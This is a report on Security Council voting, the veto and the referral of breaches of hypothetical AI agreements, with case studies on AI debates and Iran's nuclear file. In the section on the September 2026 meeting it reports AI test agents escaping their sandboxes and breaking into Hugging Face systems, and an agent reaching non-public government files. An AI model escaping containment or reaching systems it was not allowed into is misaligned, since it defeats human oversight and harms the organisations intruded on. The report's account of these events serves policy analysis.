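# Security Council referral and the veto in enforcing international AI agreements

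## How the Security Council decides, and what a veto can block

The fifteen-member United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, and it can authorise the use of force. Some treaties on dangerous technologies depend on it for enforcement. Inspectors look for breaches, and the treaty body reports their findings to the Council, which decides whether to act. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied the nuclear version of this arrangement as one of five possible models for international AI agreements.

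A negative vote by any of the Security Council's five permanent members, called a veto, defeats a substantive draft resolution that would otherwise pass. Suppose that the United States and China, the two leading AI states, join a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model and creates an AI agency with inspectors (no such agency exists today). The inspectors report that one of the two governments has let a training run go far past the cap. The agency's board agrees and refers the case to the Council, where a member drafts a resolution that orders the run to stop and cuts off the offender's supply of chips. The other fourteen members vote for the draft, but the offender votes against it, and under the Council's rules that vote is enough to defeat it.

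### From a finding to a binding order

The first two steps happen outside the Council. The treaty body makes a finding of non-compliance, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. The treaty body or a state then makes a referral, a formal report that brings the breach before the Council. In the nuclear case, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to the agency's Board, which can escalate the matter to the Council. The agency cannot punish anyone. It supplies information to the Council and to its own member states, and any punishment is up to them. The treaty's own voting rules govern both steps, so a permanent member can veto them only if the treaty's negotiators gave it that power.

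The Security Council must first put the matter on its agenda. Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out what it can do next. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. The article does not define these terms, so the members decide case by case what counts, and whether a training run could count is an open question. If the Council finds that such a threat, breach or act exists, it either recommends measures or decides on them. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, but they have no such duty to follow its recommendations.

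Before going that far, the Council can call on the parties under Article 40 to comply with provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse. This may be its most useful power for an AI breach, because a call to suspend a training run and preserve its records achieves much less once the run has finished. Provisional measures do not prejudge anyone's rights, but the Council must take account of a state's failure to comply with them.

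Article 41 covers sanctions. Its examples include cutting postal, telegraphic, radio, rail, sea and air links, as well as the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", which is broad enough to cover a ban on selling a country chips or renting it computing power. Article 42 covers force, from naval blockade upwards. The Council can turn to force without trying sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Under Article 48, it can require all members, or only some of them, to carry out its decisions.

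A referral does not trigger any of these steps by itself. The Council must vote to determine that a threat exists before it can act on one, and Article 39 sets no deadline for that vote and no default outcome if the members cannot agree. Although the Council has "primary responsibility" for peace and security under Article 24 and "shall determine" the existence of a threat under Article 39, which sounds like a duty, Articles 40, 41 and 42 set out only what it "may" do. An AI agency could therefore prove a breach beyond any technical doubt, refer it the same day, and have no legal ground for complaint if the Council heard the report and took no action.

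### Counting the votes

Under Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any of the fifteen members, while every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

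A sanctions draft that gets thirteen votes in favour, one against and one abstention passes if the opponent is an elected member but fails if it is a permanent member. Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto*, a table kept by a non-profit organisation that follows the Council's work, lists two drafts on the Middle East that the United States vetoed by this count, in December 2023 and February 2024, with the United Kingdom abstaining. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records US vetoes in June and September 2025 on votes of fourteen to one.

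A draft with eight votes in favour, none against and seven abstentions fails, because it needs at least nine votes from the fifteen members, however many abstain. An elected member's abstention therefore hurts a draft as much as a "no" vote. A similar case came up on 30 October 2026, when the Council voted on two rival drafts about Western Sahara. Russia vetoed the American draft, which had eleven votes by the count in The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The Russian draft then got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. As Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* explains, the United States did not need its veto, because the draft was six votes short. The statistics in a British government paper, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), likewise count a permanent member's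 "no" as a veto only where the draft had enough votes to pass.

The nine-vote requirement also gives the elected members some power as a group. If all five permanent members agree, they still need four more votes, so seven elected members acting together can stop them. The founders intended something like this. For the original Council of eleven, according to SCProcedure, the American and Soviet papers proposed a simple majority, and the British pointed out that the great powers would then need only one vote besides their own. The Americans suggested seven votes as a compromise. In an AI dispute, a leading AI state with enough friends or dependants on the Council might never have to cast a veto, because it could ask them to abstain.

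Abstention by a permanent member works differently. Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five to vote yes. The Council has not applied the phrase that way: in the United Nations' *Voting System*, the organisation's own short guide, a permanent member that does not fully agree with a draft may abstain and let it pass if nine others are in favour. The habit is old. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice up to 1954, lists dozens of votes on which a permanent member chose to abstain. It makes the rule a good deal softer than its text, since a government can dislike a measure, say so in public, and still not stand in its way. (The Charter also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement, so the accused state in the invented case keeps its vote on sanctions.)

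### What nine votes can do over a permanent member's objection

Two votes in September 2026 show that a veto can block a substantive decision but not a procedural one. France, which held the Council's presidency, called a briefing on the sanctions against Iran. China and Russia objected, but the Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two with two abstentions, and the briefing went ahead, according to Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'*. A week later, the United States proposed a draft to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors those sanctions. The vote was again eleven to two with two abstentions, but the Russian and Chinese vetoes blocked the draft, as reported in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

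So a permanent member alone cannot keep an AI agency's report off the agenda. The United Nations study found that in the Council's early practice, members treated the inclusion of an item, the order of items and the adjournment of a meeting as procedural without objection. They did disagree about whether invitations were procedural. In July 1946 the Council voted on whether Canada could join its discussion of the first report of the Atomic Energy Commission, the UN body then working on international control of nuclear energy. The Soviet Union voted against and claimed that the question was substantive, but the president declared the invitation adopted, nine votes to one, and asked the Canadian representative to take his seat.

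A hearing has some value because it forces the accused government to answer in public. But the same rule can also prevent a meeting when its supporters lack the votes, even if a permanent member wants it. Sievers and Daws note in the online supplement to their handbook on Council procedure that in March 2024 a procedural vote requested by France and the United States stopped a meeting that Russia wanted to hold.

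Fact-finding is harder to classify as procedural or substantive. The four governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states negotiated the Charter, issued a joint statement on voting, which the United Nations study reprints. It treats setting up the bodies that the Council needs for its work as procedural, but ordering an investigation as substantive. A technical panel sent to examine a data centre would seem to be both. Council members disagreed over this type of body in May 1948, in the debate on Czechoslovakia. Under the statement, if it is unclear whether a matter is procedural, deciding that question itself requires the concurring votes of the permanent members. A permanent member could therefore block the panel by voting first against calling it procedural and then against the panel itself, which is known as the double veto. An AI agreement avoids this problem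 if it relies on its own agency for inspections rather than on investigators sent by the Council.

A veto is also limited to new decisions, so earlier ones stay in force. The National reported that after the September vote, the British ambassador insisted that the sanctions on Iran remained fully in force without the panel (Russia and China deny, for other reasons, that they are in force at all). The effect of a veto therefore depends heavily on whether a measure expires. A measure that runs for a year at a time needs a new majority every year, with no permanent member voting against it. When both drafts failed in October 2026, the peacekeepers in Western Sahara had one day left on their mandate. Sanctions without an end date continue until the Council decides to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that decision.

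### Vetoes that leave no record

By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026): 156 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 22 by China and 18 by France. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have cast 46 vetoes since 1990. These figures understate the veto's effect, probably by a lot. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, in which the threat of a negative vote leads a draft's sponsors to weaken it until the objecting state will accept it, or to never bring it to a vote.

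No one knows how often this happens. A draft is recorded only if someone circulates it as a Council document, and in most cases, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), sponsors do that only when they expect it to pass. Explicit veto threats are known through anecdotes, and implicit ones are hardly recorded at all. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where a threatened veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities, and it suggests that a think tank or university should start documenting such threats systematically. The published count of vetoes is also biased upward, since sponsors sometimes force a vote on a draft they expect to fail, to put each government's position on record.

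In the hypothetical AI case, the veto would more likely shape the resolution without being cast. Every delegation would know how the accused state was going to vote, so a sponsor who wanted some text rather than none would first remove the sanctions, then the finding of a threat to the peace, and perhaps eventually the name of the country. The Council might then adopt the resolution unanimously, and a table of vetoes would not show that the expected veto had weakened it.

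### Why the permanent members have it

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945 and presented it at San Francisco as a condition of creating the UN. Smaller states opposed it there, some arguing that it violated the equality of sovereign states and others that fixing the great powers of 1945 in the Charter would leave the organisation unable to adapt when power shifted. Several particularly opposed extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes. According to Security Council Report, Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter, and he tore up his copy of the draft to make the point.

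In their joint statement, the sponsors pointed out that substantive decisions of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had needed the votes of all its members. The new formula therefore took a veto away from most states and gave the great powers nothing they had not had before. The sponsors' main reason was that permanent members would carry the chief responsibility for keeping the peace, and could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had opposed. Security Council Report adds that enforcement might involve the permanent members' own armed forces, and that the League had faltered without the United States.

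This leads to the best argument for the veto, which is that it prevents the Council from ordering states to act against a nuclear power. In the invented case, without the veto, the fourteen votes would give every UN member a legal duty to cut off the United States or China. If that failed, the Council could turn to blockades, which the Charter also allows. Some states would refuse, and the Council's orders would then carry less weight everywhere. If others obeyed, the Council, whose job is to keep the peace, would have set them on a course towards war with a nuclear power. People who want enforceable AI rules may find this argument unsatisfying, but the danger is real, and it is greatest when the Council acts against the states whose compliance matters most.

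The argument does not obviously justify the veto's reach. A permanent member can use it to protect another state, which is called shielding, and can use it against steps far milder than sanctions. The sponsors foresaw the second complaint and answered it by describing a "chain of events". They argued that an investigation could aggravate a dispute, its results could oblige the Council to go further, and the process could end in enforcement, so the great powers must be able to block the first step. This is a fair point about an inquiry into a great power's own conduct, but it is much weaker for a draft like the one on the Iran panel. In that case, the state under scrutiny was not a permanent member, and the experts would only have reported on sanctions that, in the view of the draft's sponsors, the Council had imposed long before.

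## Artificial intelligence before the Security Council, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council has discussed artificial intelligence in several formal meetings since July 2023, but it appears never to have adopted a resolution on the subject. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists debates, statements and warnings from outside experts, but no resolution. A state that referred a breach of an AI agreement to the Council would therefore have to argue from the Council's precedents on other dangers.

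### From the first debate to the informal dialogue

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, inspired by bodies such as the IAEA, to administer agreed monitoring and governance mechanisms for AI. He said AI would be hard to govern because private companies lead its development, powerful models are already public, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders almost without trace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told members that no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems, and that regulation without reliable measurement would fail. His warning also applies to referrals, because inspectors need reliable measurements to establish that a limit has been breached.

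The United States convened the second meeting, in December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. By the third, which the Republic of Korea held in September 2025, the United States had a new administration and took a much harder line. Its representative totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the UN press release on the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged governments to reach a consensus on global AI governance. The Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, wanted a larger role for the Council and said it could take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people.

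Members disagreed about whether AI belonged in the Council. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that some members wanted the Council to follow the technology so that it could anticipate threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried that the Council would pre-empt negotiations under way on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

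On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate. The four took no position on how to govern AI, as the Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out. France was the only permanent member to sign, and Slovenia, which had initiated the statement, left the Council that same day. On 2 September 2026, the Council held an informal dialogue on how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts, a much less contentious topic than how to restrain AI.

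### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Three weeks later, France used its presidency to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments used for such tests, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached non-public files (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

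Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. He called for licensing of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

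Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the proposals most relevant to a referral. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments. A treaty body would need this kind of verification before it could find a state non-compliant. He also proposed common tests for loss-of-control and misuse risks, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. None of his proposals called for sanctions or any other measure under Chapter VII.

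The five permanent members then set out their positions:

- **The United States** rejected any new global structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue in the Council could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. He wanted international bodies to share best practices that would help each country build its own capacity.
- **China** supported global governance and promoted its own initiative for it. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and said that technology companies should submit to regulation by law.
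- **Russia** accepted multilateral dialogue in principle, provided that it took place between governments, included all of them and proceeded by consensus. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, as saying that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control.
- **France** wanted binding international action. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules within the UN, and compared the task to the regulation of atomic energy. "The international community must now regulate AI," he said, in the account given by Siasat's *Tech leaders to UN*.
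- **The United Kingdom** wanted rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to information about what companies were doing, and stronger defences against misuse. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has Ed Miliband working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", with AI at the heart of the British presidency of the G20 in 2027. He did not propose a Council resolution.

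Repkin gave the fullest argument against using the Council. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian news agency РАПСИ, he warned that Western states carried too much weight there and might impose a self-serving approach on others, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be heard. This objection is weak for resolutions, because Russia can veto any that the West proposes. It makes more sense for briefings and agendas, which Russia cannot veto and which France had just used to put the subject before the Council.

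He also pointed to forums he thought were working. In early September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva had agreed by consensus on a report about autonomous weapons that included a working definition and terms for human control. He said cyberattacks carried out with AI belonged in the UN's new permanent mechanism on information security. But a company that trains a dangerous model for civilian use is neither deploying a weapon nor attacking a network, so it is hard to see which of these forums would deal with it.

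The American and Russian objections differ, which affects what the Council could adopt. A sponsor could try to satisfy Russia by negotiating a text in the General Assembly first and leaving its application to national governments. That would not satisfy the United States, which opposed global controls on AI in any forum. China's vote would probably depend on the measure. China objects to technological monopolies, so it may be reluctant to approve a ban on chip sales, even if it supports the rule the ban is meant to enforce.

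The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported. The United States and China did make some progress. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* described talks, ahead of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that week, on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the result a narrow deal on AI incidents. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could calm a dispute before it reached the Council, but it gives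 other states no way to raise a breach by either government.

### Whether an AI breach could threaten the peace

The Center on International Cooperation finds five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, and it does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It struggles to attribute responsibility for harm involving AI through its existing mechanisms. It has done little to work out how AI bears on a "threat to the peace" under Article 39. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including mediation and monitoring sanctions.

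The Center recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert bodies, because the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new subsidiary body. If a broken AI agreement came before the Council, an AI agency could supply much of the missing expertise and its inspectors could help with attribution, but only the Council can fill the gap on Article 39.

The Council has wide legal discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that such a threat is more of a political concept than a legal one, although the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. Three resolutions show how broadly the Council has been willing to interpret the term.

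In resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the United States, the Council treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security. In resolution 1540, of April 2004, it did the same for the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It was chiefly concerned that terrorists and other non-state actors might acquire them. In resolution 2177, of September 2014, the Council determined that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace, although the outbreak involved no attack.

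A prohibited training run most resembles the subject of resolution 1540, because the Council would be acting before any harm had occurred, on the risk that someone might acquire a dangerous capability. A loss-of-control incident is more like Ebola, since it can spread across borders without anyone intending it. If the Council can call a virus a threat to the peace, it should be able to call an AI system one even when no hostile government is behind it.

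These comparisons show that the Council could make the determination, but they are weaker evidence that it would. By 2004, states had agreed in decades of treaties that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were dangerous. They have no such agreement about large training runs. The accused government could say that it had broken a technical limit and harmed no one, and the other members would have to show that the run was dangerous as well as prohibited. The Ebola resolution also went less far than the comparison suggests. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it called on states to lift travel restrictions and send help but did not order them to.

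An incident would also have to be serious. An agent that reads files on an Australian government website has crossed a border and intruded on a state, but few members would call that a threat to international peace. Agents that shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries would make a much stronger case. Before the September meeting, a European diplomat described a more extreme scenario, in which algorithms start a war by interacting with each other, and said it clearly fell within the Council's remit, according to Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026). The Council could easily make the finding that Article 39 requires in that case, but it might act too late to have much effect on the algorithms.

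France offered a more practical argument in September, pointing out that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, including expertise that people can use to do harm. On this view, the Council could determine that a particular model helps people make biological weapons, whose proliferation it has treated as a threat since 2004, without deciding whether advanced AI is itself a threat. This reasoning would cover Amodei's proposed ban quite well. It would be less useful for a treaty that limits computing power to prevent loss of control, because a run could break the limit without any link to a weapon.

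New technology can complicate a Security Council text even on terrorism, where the Council has 25 years of practice. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 members were preparing their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over the language on technology and references to specific groups.

### Imposing AI duties on every state

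Resolution 1540 is also a model for a more ambitious step. The Council usually acts on a particular country or conflict, but in this resolution it used Chapter VII to give every state the same general duties, with no end date. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts and keep effective controls over related materials, including border and export controls. The Council set up a committee to monitor implementation and called on states to report to it.

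In an AI version, the Council could first determine that uncontrolled development of certain AI systems threatens the peace. It could then decide that every state must prohibit training runs above a set limit unless it has licensed them, secure the most capable models against theft, control exports of advanced chips, and report to a committee. These duties would bind all UN members at once, including those that had refused to sign an AI treaty. This would close a loophole, since a company could otherwise avoid the treaty's rules by moving its data centres to a country outside it.

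Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap if used as a template, however, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. An AI resolution that copied this definition would cover criminals and unlicensed companies, but not a government's own project, and perhaps not a company that trains a model under a government licence. Resolution 1540 also lets each state decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", and provides for no inspectors. Those terms might suit Russia, which insists on national control, but they would do little about a race between the leading AI states.

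Critics of resolution 1540 objected that the Council was legislating. States normally take on general duties by negotiating a treaty and choosing whether to join it, but fifteen governments had written these rules for all the others. India raised this concern in 2004, as did Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, although it voted for the resolution. Defenders answered that existing treaties left a dangerous gap in dealing with non-state actors, and that a new treaty would take years to negotiate.

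Both arguments apply to AI, and the objection is probably stronger there. The United States and China would help write rules for a technology in which they lead, and could veto any attempt to enforce those rules against them. Poorer states might reasonably suspect that limits on training would keep them permanently behind. At the September 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework because a few countries and companies held so much power over everyone else. A resolution drafted by those same countries may not be the framework he wanted. The sponsors could meet part of the objection by first negotiating the rules in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, and then asking the Council to make them binding.

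The sponsors would still have to avoid a veto. China might abstain on a measure that it disliked but did not want to be seen blocking. Under the position that Kratsios set out in September 2026, the United States would have to vote against it. If a later American government let the measure pass, the United States could not cancel its duties under the resolution alone, but it could veto any later draft that imposed sanctions on it for breaking them.

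## Iran: referral, sanctions and the snapback clause, 2003 to 2026

In 2015, the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, but tried to prevent a future veto from blocking their return. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" clause in August 2025. Most Council members hold that the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China deny this, and have blocked the work of the committee and panel of experts that should oversee the sanctions.

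### From the inspectors to the Council

Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Like every other party without nuclear weapons, it must accept the IAEA's safeguards, which are accounts and inspections designed to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and "shall report" it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board has few penalties of its own. It can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for nuclear materials and equipment back, and the agency can suspend a state's membership rights.

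In practice, reporting is much less automatic than the word "shall" suggests, according to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016). IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. States' safeguards agreements with the agency do not use the word, and they let the Board judge what counts as a breach and whether to report it. They also let the Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. A state that keeps inspectors out can therefore end up before the Council even if nobody has proved that it diverted anything. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because inspectors who cannot enter a data centre will rarely be able to prove what someone trained there.

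In Iran's case, the Director General was the first to use his discretion. In 2002, allegations emerged that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The United States wanted the agency to use the term "non-compliance" to trigger a referral. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were trying to negotiate with Iran and preferred to wait. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked his lawyers, who advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and whether to use the word. His November 2003 report described "breaches" instead, and the Board copied his language.

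On 24 September 2005, the IAEA Board formally found that the breaches detailed in the report of November 2003 constituted non-compliance. The finding relied on breaches reported almost two years earlier, which shows that the delay had little to do with evidence. The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions (IAEA, 2005). Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The Board did not yet refer the case to the Security Council. Straw (2005), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, said openly that the Board had found Iran non-compliant "whilst deferring" the report to the Council. The Board voted to report Iran on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

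Almost 27 months had passed since ElBaradei's report. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended uranium enrichment for much of that period while it negotiated with the Europeans. But the suspension ended when the talks broke down, and by then the Board had also shown that it could treat a duty to report as optional.

The Board chose to report Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", Findlay writes, and the Council took no action. He says the Board is reluctant to refer cases because its members are governments with their own allegiances, the evidence is seldom overwhelming, and some members would rather keep a case in Vienna than hand it to a Council where any permanent member can veto action. The possibility of a veto can therefore affect whether the Board refers a case.

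### Six resolutions, 2006 to 2010

After a warning in a presidential statement, the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran in four years.

| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | First sanctions: a ban on nuclear and missile supplies, asset freezes, and a sanctions committee |
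| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports and more asset freezes |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Travel ban on named people and wider trade restrictions |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, limits on ballistic missile activity, and a panel of experts |

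Only elected members dissented. Qatar voted against the first resolution, and Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a nuclear fuel swap with Iran, voted against Resolution 1929, and Lebanon abstained.

Russia and China let the resolutions pass after getting much of what they opposed removed. Russia was building a reactor for Iran at Bushehr, and it had the project exempted from resolution 1737. It also had a mandatory travel ban weakened, so that states were only asked to be vigilant and required to notify the sanctions committee when a listed person travelled. The sanctions resolutions cite Article 41, which covers measures short of force, so that nobody could read them as permission to attack Iran. The 2010 ban on heavy weapons used the categories of the UN's arms register, which did not cover the air-defence missiles Russia had agreed to sell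 to Iran, though Russia later cancelled the sale itself. China bought Iranian oil, and the Council never banned the oil trade.

They probably had reasons beyond these concessions. Neither wanted another state to acquire nuclear weapons, both took part in the talks with Iran, and Iran's record of concealment made Iran hard to defend. They may also have preferred UN sanctions because they could limit them, unlike American and European sanctions, which came anyway.

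The sanctions did not stop enrichment, but they gave the six governments negotiating with Iran something to trade. Findlay calls it pointless for the IAEA to report on whether Iran was obeying the Council's enrichment ban, because Iran had made clear from the outset that it would never accept one. Iran did cooperate on other matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan that settled most of the agency's open questions, apart from those about possible military work.

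### How the snapback clause works

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. This created a problem for the Western governments, because Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal after the Council had lifted the existing ones.

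The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, deals with this in paragraphs 11 and 12:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
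3. If the Council adopts the resolution, the sanctions stay lifted. If it does not, the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The process stops if the notifying state tells the Council in time that the issue has been resolved. The deal also provides for a dispute procedure before anyone goes to the Council, which begins in a joint commission of the participants and can move up to foreign ministers and an advisory board. This procedure can last up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

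Imposing sanctions normally requires nine votes with no permanent member against, but under snapback that requirement applies to keeping sanctions lifted. Suppose the United Kingdom gives notice and the other fourteen members vote to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Kingdom can defeat that resolution by voting against it, and the sanctions return. Russia and China cannot veto the return because it happens without a resolution.

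The clause also requires no finding by the IAEA, only one participant's belief that the deal has been breached. This avoids the years of argument that preceded the first referral but makes the clause easier to abuse. Iran's main protection was that it could stop performing its own commitments. The resolution notes Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so.

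The UN Security Council (2015) adopted the resolution by fifteen votes to none, so Russia and China both agreed to give up a veto they would otherwise have had. The concession had limits, however, and the clause does not apply retroactively to contracts signed while the sanctions were lifted. Under paragraph 8, the whole arrangement would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file. Under paragraph 9, this would not happen if the old sanctions had already returned. Paragraph 27 provides that the deal's provisions should not be considered a precedent for any other state.

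### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but still notified the Council of Iranian non-performance in August 2020. In a legal memorandum to the Council, the United States (2020) argued that resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to start snapback, and that its departure had affected only the deal, which was a non-binding political arrangement. The resolution does name the United States among the participants.

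Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the attempt. Most argued that a state could not use a participant's rights after announcing that it had stopped participating. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said it was not in a position to take further action, and no president submitted the draft that paragraph 11 requires. After thirty days, the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

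The American reading had some basis, because the resolution does not specify what happens to a participant that leaves. It also does not specify who decides whether a notice is valid. In 2020, the other members settled the matter by acting as if no notice had been given. The clause was supposed to be automatic, but in practice it depended on most of the Council agreeing that someone had triggered it.

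### The European notice of August 2025

After the American withdrawal, Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits and enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) warned that they would trigger snapback by the end of August. Security Council Report notes that the process would then finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

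On 28 August, the E3 (2025) gave notice, "each acting individually", so each government's notice could stand even if a challenge to the others succeeded. They cited Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They said Iran had not taken up their offer to extend resolution 2231 temporarily if it restored the IAEA's access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

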